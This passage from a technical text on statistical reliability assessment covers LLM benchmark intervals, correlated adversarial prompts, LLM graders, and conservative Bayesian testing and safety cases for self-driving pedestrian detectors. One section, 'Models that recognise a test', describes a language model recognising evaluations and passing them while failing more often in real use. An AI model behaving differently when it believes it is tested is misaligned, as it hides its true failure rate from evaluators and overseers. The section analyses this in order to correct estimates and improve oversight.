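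HIP-LLM also replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports the range of posteriors they produce. For example, the detector in the first section made 8 errors in 100 images. If the developers accept any Beta(a, b) prior with a between 1 and 2 and b between 1 and 98, the posterior mean can be anywhere from 4.5% to 9.7%. This set includes the uniform prior and the stronger prior based on the earlier version of the detector, so the developers don't have to choose between them. A wide range shows that the conclusion depends on the prior, and collecting more data reduces that dependence.

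Within a domain, the subdomains share a prior, so results in one affect the estimates for the others. HIP-LLM treats different domains as independent, on the grounds that coding and law require different skills. That is debatable, since a model that is better at one is often better at the other. HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. Agents that keep a memory between tasks can carry a mistake from one task into the next, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such agents need a different kind of reliability model.

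### Intervals for small tests

With fewer than 100 test cases, the choice of interval formula can decide the result. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared methods in simulations with pass rates from 2% to 98% and built the best ones into the evalstats software package. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true rate, on average and in the worst setting. The last column shows each formula's upper limit on the failure rate after 50 cases without a failure.

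| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width | Upper limit after 0 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 7.1% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points | 4.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 7.1% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 0% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 0% |

The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, while the bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the observed cases. When a test has no failures, both methods return an interval of zero width because the observed results don't vary. If the true failure rate is 2%, 74% of tests with 15 cases will contain no failures, and both methods will then wrongly imply that failures are impossible. Even with 100 cases, the intervals from both methods contained the true rate only about 91% of the time.

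The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian credible interval with a Beta(½, ½) prior, had the best combined score for width and coverage. Arawjo recommends Wilson's formula instead, but only to keep the package consistently frequentist. Either is a sensible default. Clopper–Pearson is wider, but its coverage never fell below 95%, so it is the safest of the five if overconfidence would be dangerous.

Comparing two models on the same questions needs a different formula. For pass/fail results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, whose coverage never fell below 91.7%. A Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues had coverage as low as 89.0% and took much longer to run.

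None of these simulations tested failure rates as low as the detector's 0.1%. They also assumed independent cases and, for the figures in the table, correct scores. No interval formula can make up for dependent cases or incorrect scores.

### Related prompts

Benchmark authors often write several versions of one question or one attack. If the model fails on the first version, it will probably fail on the others, so the extra versions add little information. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

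Often nobody has labelled which prompts belong to the same group. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, find the groups by measuring how similar the prompts are in meaning. Their model treats the number of groups as unknown, gives all prompts in a group the same success rate, and averages the groups with equal weight. They tested it on two small language models and four sets of adversarial prompts, with 25 runs per prompt. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The correction reduced the error in predicting results on unseen prompts by 4% to 73%.

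The corrected estimates still depend on how the prompts are grouped. For one model and one set of attacks, the average success rate was 31% and the corrected estimate was 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%. When the researchers used groups based on human labels, the estimate was 20%, well outside that interval. The groups are also weighted equally, so a group with one unusual prompt counts as much as a group with 50 common ones. This keeps repeated prompts from dominating the result, but estimating the failure rate in actual use still requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of prompt occurs.

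The same experiment shows that giving every prompt an independent uniform prior can make estimates inaccurate. On prompts about JavaScript, the success rate was 4%, but a model with these priors estimated 7%.

### Graders that make mistakes

Evaluators increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. If failures are rare, even a good grader can badly distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose 1% of answers are failures, and the grader flags 90% of those but also 2% of the good answers. It will flag 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, of all answers. As it grades more answers, the Beta posterior narrows around 2.9% instead of the true 1%.

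High agreement with human graders doesn't guarantee that the results are safe to use. When Arawjo simulated scores from 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers commonly call "almost perfect". For pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

The remedy that Arawjo recommends is *prediction-powered inference*, which combines the grader's scores with human labels for a random sample of the answers:

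estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose the grader flags 2.9% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it flags 15 (3.0%), while humans find six failures (1.2%), five of which the grader also flagged. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.1%, but it is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because the grader's ten false alarms add more noise than its scores remove. The best λ here is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 1.2%, as precise as one from about 670 human labels alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In this example, the squared correlation is about 0.27.

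The correction requires humans to check a random sample of answers. If they check only the answers that look suspicious, the correction can make the estimate worse. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes another approach, a statistical framework for assessing the graders while also answering the evaluator's main question.

Field data have a similar problem, because they include only the failures that were noticed. If the vehicle's radar or later video frames reveal only half of the people the detector missed, the estimated failure rate will be half the true one.

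### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell that a prompt is part of a test and may behave differently as a result. A camera-based detector has no such ability, but for a language model this threatens the whole inference. Its test results then come from a mixture of two failure rates:

test rate = q × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

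where q is the share of test cases that the model recognises. The rate in real use may be close to the second one alone.

Suppose a model fails on five of 1,000 test tasks. A uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval of 0.2% to 1.2% for its failure rate. If the model recognised 800 of the tasks as tests and passed them all, the five failures came from the other 200 tasks, and the interval for real use is 1.1% to 5.7%. The counts are the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from them which interval is right. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that classifies a task as a harmless simulation may take risks that it would avoid in real use.

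Evaluators can check a model's output for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without its output showing this. They can also build tests from records of real tasks, which makes the tests harder to recognise, or monitor the model in real use with a human approving its actions. If they have only test results, they should treat the ratio of the failure rate in use to the failure rate in tests as another unknown with its own prior. More tests of the same kind will not narrow that prior. If the evaluators think the rate in use could be anywhere from a third of the test rate to three times it, even a million tests will leave a ninefold range for the rate in use.

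## Supporting claims about very rare failures

The pedestrian detector in the previous section missed a person ten times in 10,000 approaches, so its developers could estimate the failure rate from observed failures. But the failures that matter most for safety may be so rare that a realistic number of tests produces none. The estimated failure rate then depends on the number of tests and, much more than in the detector example, on the prior.

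Suppose an assessor, the person who judges whether the evidence is good enough, wants to be 95% sure that the hypothetical detector misses a person in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches.

### How many tests without a failure

With a uniform prior and n tests without a failure, the Beta update gives a Beta(1, n + 1) posterior for the failure rate θ. Its density is (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n, and integrating this from 0 to a bound b gives

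P(θ ≤ b | no failures in n tests) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1)

Setting this to 0.95 gives n + 1 = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b), which is close to 3/b for small b. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs 29,955 tests. A bound ten times smaller needs about ten times as many.

Many good detectors would fail at least once in 30,000 tests. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing them all without a failure. If it fails once, the number of tests required rises to about 47,000.

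The uniform prior is also a strange choice at this scale, because it gives only a 0.01% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior from the previous section would require about 19,200 tests. Neither prior is based on knowledge of the detector, yet the choice between them changes the number of tests by about a third.

### The RAND mileage figures

The same arithmetic gives very long distances for vehicles. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organization RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. It uses the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. It applies the classical formula n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − b), where C is the confidence level. Using a uniform prior instead changes the result by one mile.

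The table shows the miles needed at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
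| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

Driverless mileage has since grown to just short of 275 million miles, the smallest figure for deaths, which is enough only if nobody died. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Because these figures combine deaths with serious injuries, they do not give a death rate.

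The evidence is already strong for more common events, as the table suggests. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covered only about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

One objection to the RAND figures is that they assume an arbitrary fleet of 100 cars. In a mailing-list exchange, the software engineer Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A huge fleet's record can show in retrospect that it was safe, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a new type of vehicle doesn't have that record yet. Strigini's answer is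 right, and it applies again whenever a company replaces the software.

### Finding the worst prior

The RAND calculation uses only mileage. Developers usually know more, for example from simulations or from checks on a simple backup system that can stop the vehicle. A Bayesian prior can include this knowledge, but a full prior must assign a probability to every range of failure rates, and few assessors could justify that much detail. When a test shows no failures, the unjustified details can determine the answer.

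Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. For the detector, it works as follows:

1. The assessor states a *partial prior*, which contains only what the evidence supports. Here it is 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the developers' engineering goal.
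2. The method considers every prior that agrees with this statement, however it spreads the 90% below the goal and the other 10% above it.
3. It finds the prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim after the tests.
4. The assessor reports that lowest confidence.

Of the infinitely many such priors, the worst makes a clean test record as unlikely as possible if the claim is true and as likely as possible if the claim is false. It therefore puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate that the statement allows for this part, and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is barely false. If the 10% were placed between the two rates, it would count in favour of the claim.

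Write a for the prior confidence, ε for the goal and b for the claimed bound. After n tests without a failure, the lowest confidence in the claim is

a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

With a = 0.9, the confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 tests without a failure. A detector with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 92% chance of passing them all, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 44% chance. The confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.92 / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44), or 95%.

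The method can't support a claim stronger than the goal. If the assessor wanted to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 200,000, the worst prior would assign no probability to rates that low, so even a billion tests without a failure would not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the assessor never stated a belief about such low rates.

The worst prior also depends on the question. After 1,000 clean tests, the prior described above gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 55,000. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate moves the 10% of probability up to a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which raises the expected rate to about 1 in 20,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior from one question for another always makes the result too optimistic. An assessor who needs both a confidence level and an expected failure rate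 has to find the worst prior for each separately.

### How much depends on the 90%

The saving from 30,000 tests to 8,300 comes entirely from the prior confidence. The table shows how the number of tests changes with it.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor is already 95% confident that the detector meets a stricter standard than the claim, so no tests are needed. Zhao and colleagues found that the evidence needed for vehicles also depends on prior confidence. To show that a car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car's rate is 100 times lower than the human rate needs 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, well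 above RAND's 275 million.

The tests contribute little to the final confidence. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the assessor wants 19 to 1, or 95%, so the 8,300 tests only have to roughly double the odds. If the assessor stated 90% but the evidence justified only 70%, the true lowest confidence after these tests would be 83% rather than 95%.

In 1993, Strigini and Bev Littlewood made a similar argument about airliners, for which the target was an accident probability of one in a billion per hour. The hours flown before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence. For example, 10,000 hours without an accident can raise the odds by only about 0.001%.

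An assessor therefore has to defend the 90% at least as carefully as the tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults, then lowering that figure to allow for doubts about the data. Suppose the assessor finds eight comparable detectors, all of which met the goal. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next one will also meet it is 9/10. The calculation is simple, but each of the eight needs a record long enough to show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and each must resemble the new detector in relevant ways. Few makers of learned detectors will have such a history.

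The figure usually also depends on expert judgment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how formal elicitation can help. An interviewer gives experts the test reports, robustness analyses and records of how the software was developed, then asks how surprised they would be by various outcomes. The protocol makes their judgment open to inspection and less prone to bias. It does not identify a single correct number, so if both 80% and 90% are defensible, the assessor should report the result for each. For the detector, that is 17,300 tests at 80% and 8,300 at 90%.

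The assessor must also keep the two kinds of evidence separate. If the experts based their 90% partly on 5,000 simulated approaches, the assessor can't also count those approaches towards the 8,300.

### What one failure does

If the detector fails once in n tests, the likelihood of a failure rate θ is proportional to θ(1 − θ)^(n−1). This is zero at θ = 0, since a perfect detector cannot fail. The assessor's statement allows a prior that puts the whole 90% at a rate of zero. Under that prior, one failure moves all of the posterior probability to rates above 1 in 10,000. The statement then allows confidence in the claim to be as low as zero, and no number of further tests can raise that minimum.

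To avoid this, the assessor needs a *lower limit* on the failure rate, a value that the detector's true rate is certainly not below. The worst prior then puts the 90% probability at this limit, where a failure is very unlikely but possible. The table shows the total number of tests needed for 95% confidence if the detector fails exactly one of them and the prior confidence is still 90%.

| Lower limit on the failure rate | Total tests |
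|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 54,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 77,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 123,000 |

With a limit of 1 in 100 million, a single failure multiplies the required testing by 12, from 8,300 to 100,000. With a uniform prior, it raises the requirement only from 30,000 to 47,000. The difference is similar in road testing. Zhao and colleagues calculated the distance needed to claim a rate of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and their conservative method, with 90% prior confidence, requires 3.88 billion.

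The table shows that, oddly, an assessor who thinks the detector could not possibly be very good needs fewer tests. A high lower limit on the failure rate looks modest but makes the claim easier to support, so the limit needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues use one in a million billion per mile for deaths, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the driving software is perfect. For detectors, Salako and Muhammad point to large benchmark comparisons in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors. These results show that current detectors are imperfect, but they hardly establish whether the limit should be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1 billion. An assessor who isn't willing to exclude the lower rates has to lower the limit.

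### Logs that do not separate false alarms from misses

A detector can fail by missing a person or by raising a false alarm, but many logs record only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that using the worst prior may not make up for this missing detail.

They write P for the probability of a false alarm, Q for the probability of a miss, and make claims about the total, P + Q. If the log gives only the number of failures k in n cases, the likelihood is proportional to

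(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n−k)

If it records k₁ false alarms and k₂ misses, the likelihood is proportional to

P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n−k₁−k₂)

Four theorems give the lowest confidence for each kind of log, given either a lower limit on the total failure rate or a separate lower limit on the rate of each kind of failure. All four give the same answer until the first failure, after which their answers differ.

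Suppose the pedestrian detector has failed once, and the goal, the claim and the 90% figure now refer to its total failure rate. If the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred and the lower limit on the total is 1 in 100 million, the assessor needs 100,000 tests, as before.

Now suppose the log identifies the failure as a miss. A lower limit on the total still allows a prior under which a good detector sometimes raises a false alarm but never misses anyone. The observed miss is impossible for that detector, so the lowest confidence drops to zero and stays there however many tests follow. The assessor with the less detailed log would have reported 95% after 100,000 tests and believed that this was the worst case.

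Setting a separate lower limit for each kind of failure makes recovery possible again. If the assessor can justify limits of 1 in 200 million, the detector needs about 118,000 tests. The number of tests needed differs little between the two logs here, but the difference can be very large. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, software fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. With separate counts, it needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to regain the lost confidence, around 1,000 times as many as with the less detailed log.

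This happens because, for any fixed prior, the confidence given only the number of failures is a weighted average of the confidences for every possible split into false alarms and misses. That average can't be lower than the confidence for the split that is worst for the claim, and it may be higher. The assessor can avoid this problem by calculating the lowest confidence for each possible split and reporting the smallest. With two failures, the possible splits are two false alarms, one of each, and two misses. Without separate lower limits, the reported confidence is again zero.

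A lowest confidence of zero means that the assessor's stated beliefs still allow an explanation under which the claim is certainly false. It doesn't mean that the detector is unsafe. Most engineers would find it hard to believe that a detector can never miss anyone, so they should state separate limits before testing. A limit added only after the first miss looks like an attempt to rescue the claim.

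Recording the type of failure can be difficult. If the vehicle brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The developers have to use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened if it had not braked. Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in the resulting failure labels.

### Tests that are not independent

The calculations so far also assume that one test result does not affect the chance that the next test fails. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The results are independent if λ equals the failure rate, and failures cluster if λ is higher.

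For the detector, suppose the assessor keeps the 90% prior confidence in the goal and gives a 1% probability to clustered results. The worst prior puts this 1% on a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 with λ = 1, so the tests either all succeed or all fail. Such a detector has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, whether it faces 100 tests or a million. A detector with independent results that only just meets the goal of 1 in 100,000 has a 92% chance of a clean record over 8,300 tests but only a 0.7% chance over 500,000.

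A long record without failures therefore begins to count against the claim. The lowest confidence reaches 95% after about 10,100 tests, slightly later than with independent tests, and peaks at 98% after about 45,000. It falls below 95% again after about 156,000 and is 38% after 500,000 tests without a failure. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for an assessor with 75% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

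This counterintuitive result makes sense because a suspiciously clean record can come from flawed testing. The tests may all have been too easy, for example because the vehicles drove only in conditions in which this detector never fails, or the test equipment may not have recorded the failures.

Software that could be free of faults is an exception. If the 90% refers to a failure rate of exactly zero, the assessor would expect a good system to keep a clean record however long it runs. The lowest confidence then keeps rising, towards 98.9% in this example. Salako and Zhao apply this to protection systems for nuclear reactors, which can be simple enough to contain no faults. Assuming a failure rate of zero would be hard to defend for a detector that learned its task from images.

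In this model, a few isolated failures show that the tests do not all succeed or fail together. With enough later successes, the lowest confidence can then approach 100%, which it could not do if there had been no failures. Each failure still adds a lot to the testing required, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones.

The developers should collect evidence that their tests are independent, because more tests of the same kind can't remove doubt about this. They can choose approaches at random from many separate drives, and plant known failures to check that the test equipment records them.

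### When the software changes

A clean record is direct evidence only about the version of the software that produced it. After an update, the assessor may still have good reason to believe that the new version is no worse, and Zhao and colleagues extend the method to use that belief. The assessor keeps the earlier 90% for the old version and adds a probability, φ, that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. The method then finds the worst joint prior for the two rates.

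Suppose the old detector has just passed its 8,300 tests. The table shows how many tests the new version must complete without a failure before the assessor can make the same claim about it. The last column shows Zhao and colleagues' results for a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra tests for the detector | Extra miles for the car |
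|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 2,400 | 19 million |
| 80% | 21,900 | 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, every old test counts as a test of the new version, but at 80% confidence the new version needs far more testing than the old one did. The assessor could ignore the old version and start again with 8,300 tests only with 90% prior confidence that the new version itself meets the goal. Here the assessor has stated only that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the developers can support the 90% directly for the new version, starting again gives the better argument.

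More testing of the old version helps only up to a point, because an extremely long record without failures also supports the explanation that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one isn't. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a vehicle moved to another city, where φ is the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous for it.

They also advise against basing safety claims on the trend in *disengagements*, the times when a human driver takes over from the software. Extrapolating this trend can help a company plan its work, but fewer takeovers do not by themselves show that the failures that cause fatal crashes have become rarer.

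### Building confidence in stages

Developers may be unable to test a self-driving vehicle enough before deploying it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem as circular, because only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify it. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on testing, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and a sound safety culture together.

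Staged deployment reduces this circularity. The company starts with a few vehicles, and their safe operation provides evidence for a larger second stage. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed this idea into a form of CBI that others call "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports their argument that the practice is inevitable because safety claims made before operation have a real chance of being wrong. Their method calculates a lower bound on the probability that the next stage will pass without a failure, so the company can keep each stage small enough for the risk to be acceptable.

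For the detector, let n be the number of failure-free approaches so far and m the number in the next stage. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the worst prior again puts 90% at ε = 1 in 100,000 and 10% at some higher rate q. The lowest probability of no failure in the next stage is the minimum over q of

[0.9(1 − ε)^(n+m) + 0.1(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [0.9(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − q)^n]

For a next stage of 1,000 approaches, this gives the following results.

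| Failure-free approaches so far | Lowest probability of no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% |
| 8,300 | 98.6% |
| 30,000 | 98.9% |

The earliest approaches provide the most information but also carry the most risk, so that is when the company most needs a safety driver, low speeds or other protection that does not depend on the detector. After 30,000 approaches, further successes hardly change the result, because even a detector that exactly meets the goal has a 1% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 approaches.

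That remaining risk grows with the fleet. In a stage of a million approaches, a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would miss about ten people, so a long safe record does not justify the next stage however large it is. The company has to decide what total risk it can accept and stop expanding when the next stage would exceed it.

Staging also raises a question of fairness, because people on the road during the early stages take a risk that mostly benefits later users. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favours early adoption on the grounds that driverless vehicles would make roads much safer sooner. Whether that justifies the risk depends on how likely the improvement is and on who agreed to it, and neither follows from Bayes' rule. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, along with regulations that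 change as evidence comes in.

The company should also decide before the first stage what it will do after a failure. In the detector example, one miss can raise the required number of approaches from 8,300 to 100,000 or more. A company that already has thousands of vehicles on the road will be tempted to call the miss bad luck and carry on. That will be harder if it has agreed with the regulator in advance to return to the previous stage.

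## Using the results in a safety case

A detector that misses at most 1 person in 10,000 may be good enough in one vehicle but dangerous in another, depending on what else can stop the vehicle. A *safety case* connects such a result to the decision to deploy. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-case templates for autonomous systems with learned components. Their cases have three basic elements. A *claim* is an assertion about the system, *evidence* is the facts that support it, and an *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence or narrower claims justify the claim above them. "The vehicle is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developers keep breaking it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each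 one.

Every step also needs a *side claim*, which states what must be true for the step to work. For example, 8,300 clean test approaches support a claim about the hypothetical pedestrian detector's failure rate only if the tests resemble real use.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A *rebutting* defeater, such as repeated misses at one crossing, directly contradicts a claim. An *undermining* defeater, such as a finding that the test equipment lost records of some failures, casts doubt on the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater, such as a finding that the test drives avoided rain, casts doubt on the step from evidence to claim.

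Bayesian results can enter the case at several points. The table gives three for the detector, using invented numbers.

| Result | Claim it supports | Side claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Of 20,000 images with outputs near 0.05%, 10 show a person | At this output, the true frequency is below the 0.1% braking threshold | The images come from the right roads and their labels are correct |
| A monitor flags 190 of 200 images taken through a dirty lens | The monitor catches at least 90% of such images | The 200 images show dirt as it occurs in use |
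| The detector passes 8,300 tests, with 90% prior confidence in its engineering goal | It misses at most 1 person in 10,000 | The tests are independent and representative, and the 90% is justified |

The first result shows that the confidence is calibrated where the vehicle relies on it. It does not bound how many people the vehicle fails to detect, so the safety case also needs a bound on the failure rate, like the one in the third row.

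The second result supports a requirement on a monitor. With a uniform prior, there is about a 99% probability that the monitor catches at least 90% of dirty-lens images. Bloomfield and colleagues' monitor template includes separate guards for the environment, system health and system behaviour, and recovery actions. The developers would also need to show that the vehicle responds safely to an alarm, following deferral rules like those described earlier, and that false alarms are rare enough for people to leave the monitor on.

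### From a system target to a requirement

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) work through this process from hazards down to a classifier. They first replace the claim "the system is acceptably safe" with "the system meets all its safety requirements", supported by the side claim that these requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

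To find the hazards, they use a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team of experts goes through the system and asks what would happen if each part deviated from its design. Guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" prompt the discussion. In one example, an underwater vehicle inspects industrial equipment. If its object detector sends a wrong value to the obstacle-avoidance software, the vehicle may come too close to the equipment or hit it. The proposed mitigations include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier, and keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertainty is high, which works only if the uncertainty estimate is good.

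They then link causes to consequences in chains of events and combine the chains into a *fault tree*. With an OR gate, any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above it, while with an AND gate, all of them must happen. They can calculate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of components, or work down from a tolerable risk to requirements on the components.

Suppose the pedestrian vehicle may hit a person in at most 1 in 5 million approaches. It hits someone if its brakes fail, or if the camera detector misses the person and a radar system misses them too. For such small probabilities,

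P(hit) ≈ P(brakes fail) + P(detector misses) × P(radar misses, given that the detector missed)

If the brakes fail in 1 in 10 million approaches, half of the permitted risk remains. If the radar misses 1 in 1,000 of the people the detector missed, the detector can miss up to 1 in 10,000 people without exceeding that remaining half. That limit is the claim examined in the previous section.

The radar's miss rate must be measured on cases the detector missed. Heavy spray could affect both the camera and the radar, so a radar that misses 1 in 1,000 people overall might miss 1 in 50 of those the detector missed. The detector could then be allowed to miss no more than 1 in 200,000 people. With a uniform prior, this would raise the number of tests without a miss needed for 95% confidence from about 30,000 to about 600,000.

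The target for the fault tree's top event must come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues suggest benchmarking the underwater vehicle against human divers or remote operators, but they found little data on human performance and set no numerical target. Their safety case therefore shows how to derive a requirement, but does not establish that the vehicle meets one.

### Estimating the classifier's misclassification probability

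For the classifier, the quantity of interest is the probability that it gets the next input wrong. Dong and colleagues divide all possible inputs into small regions, or *cells*, and write this probability as

λ = Σ Op_i × λ_i

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, according to the operational profile, and λ_i is the probability of an error within that cell. If three cells have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% in use and error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the total is 2.27%. Most of it comes from the rarest cell. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be about 7%.

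The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that all the inputs in one cell should have the same true label. The developers estimate this size from the smallest distance between examples with different labels.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by *kernel density estimation*, which places a small smooth bump over each recorded input and adds the bumps up.
3. Sample random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
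4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and combine their variances to get an upper confidence bound.

The third step adds evidence about *robustness*, which is whether the answer stays right when the input changes slightly. It also needs a true label for every cell. If all the labelled examples in a cell have the same label, the method uses that label. If their labels differ, it cautiously assumes that the classifier is always wrong in that cell. If the cell is empty, it uses the majority of the classifier's predictions there as the true label.

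The table compares the ordinary test error with the estimated misclassification probability. In the first three rows, the inputs are points on a square. *Adversarial training* means training on images that an algorithm has altered to cause errors.

| Data and training | Test error | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points, challenge set by Siemens | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
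| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| MNIST digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On the photographs, ordinary training gave the lower test error, but adversarial training gave the lower misclassification probability once the estimate included small random changes to the images. Accounting for robustness can therefore change which network is chosen, and the better choice depends on whether such changes occur in use. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, but real variation from lighting or weather makes some inputs more likely than others.

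The new method's estimates for points are lower than the test error in all three cases, even though the test error already estimates the same probability directly if the test points follow the operational profile. On the Siemens data, even the method's 97.5% upper bound is only 0.49%. One likely reason is the rule for empty cells, which gives a perfect score to a classifier that is consistently wrong throughout such a cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs from those regions. An assessor should not accept an estimate well below the test error without an explanation.

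Dong and colleagues see the estimator, which is not Bayesian, as a source of prior knowledge for conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method in the previous section. A low estimate, after an allowance for doubts about its assumptions, could help justify the 90% prior confidence used there.

### The underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues applied the method to two vehicles. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a wave tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They collected its training images in a larger simulated pool. The second was Jackal, a physical ground robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Both vehicles used the object detector YOLOv3, and both studies compared ordinary with adversarial training.

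The table gives the *average precision* on test images. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

| Vehicle and objects | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, mean of six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Underwater, docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground, mean of five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
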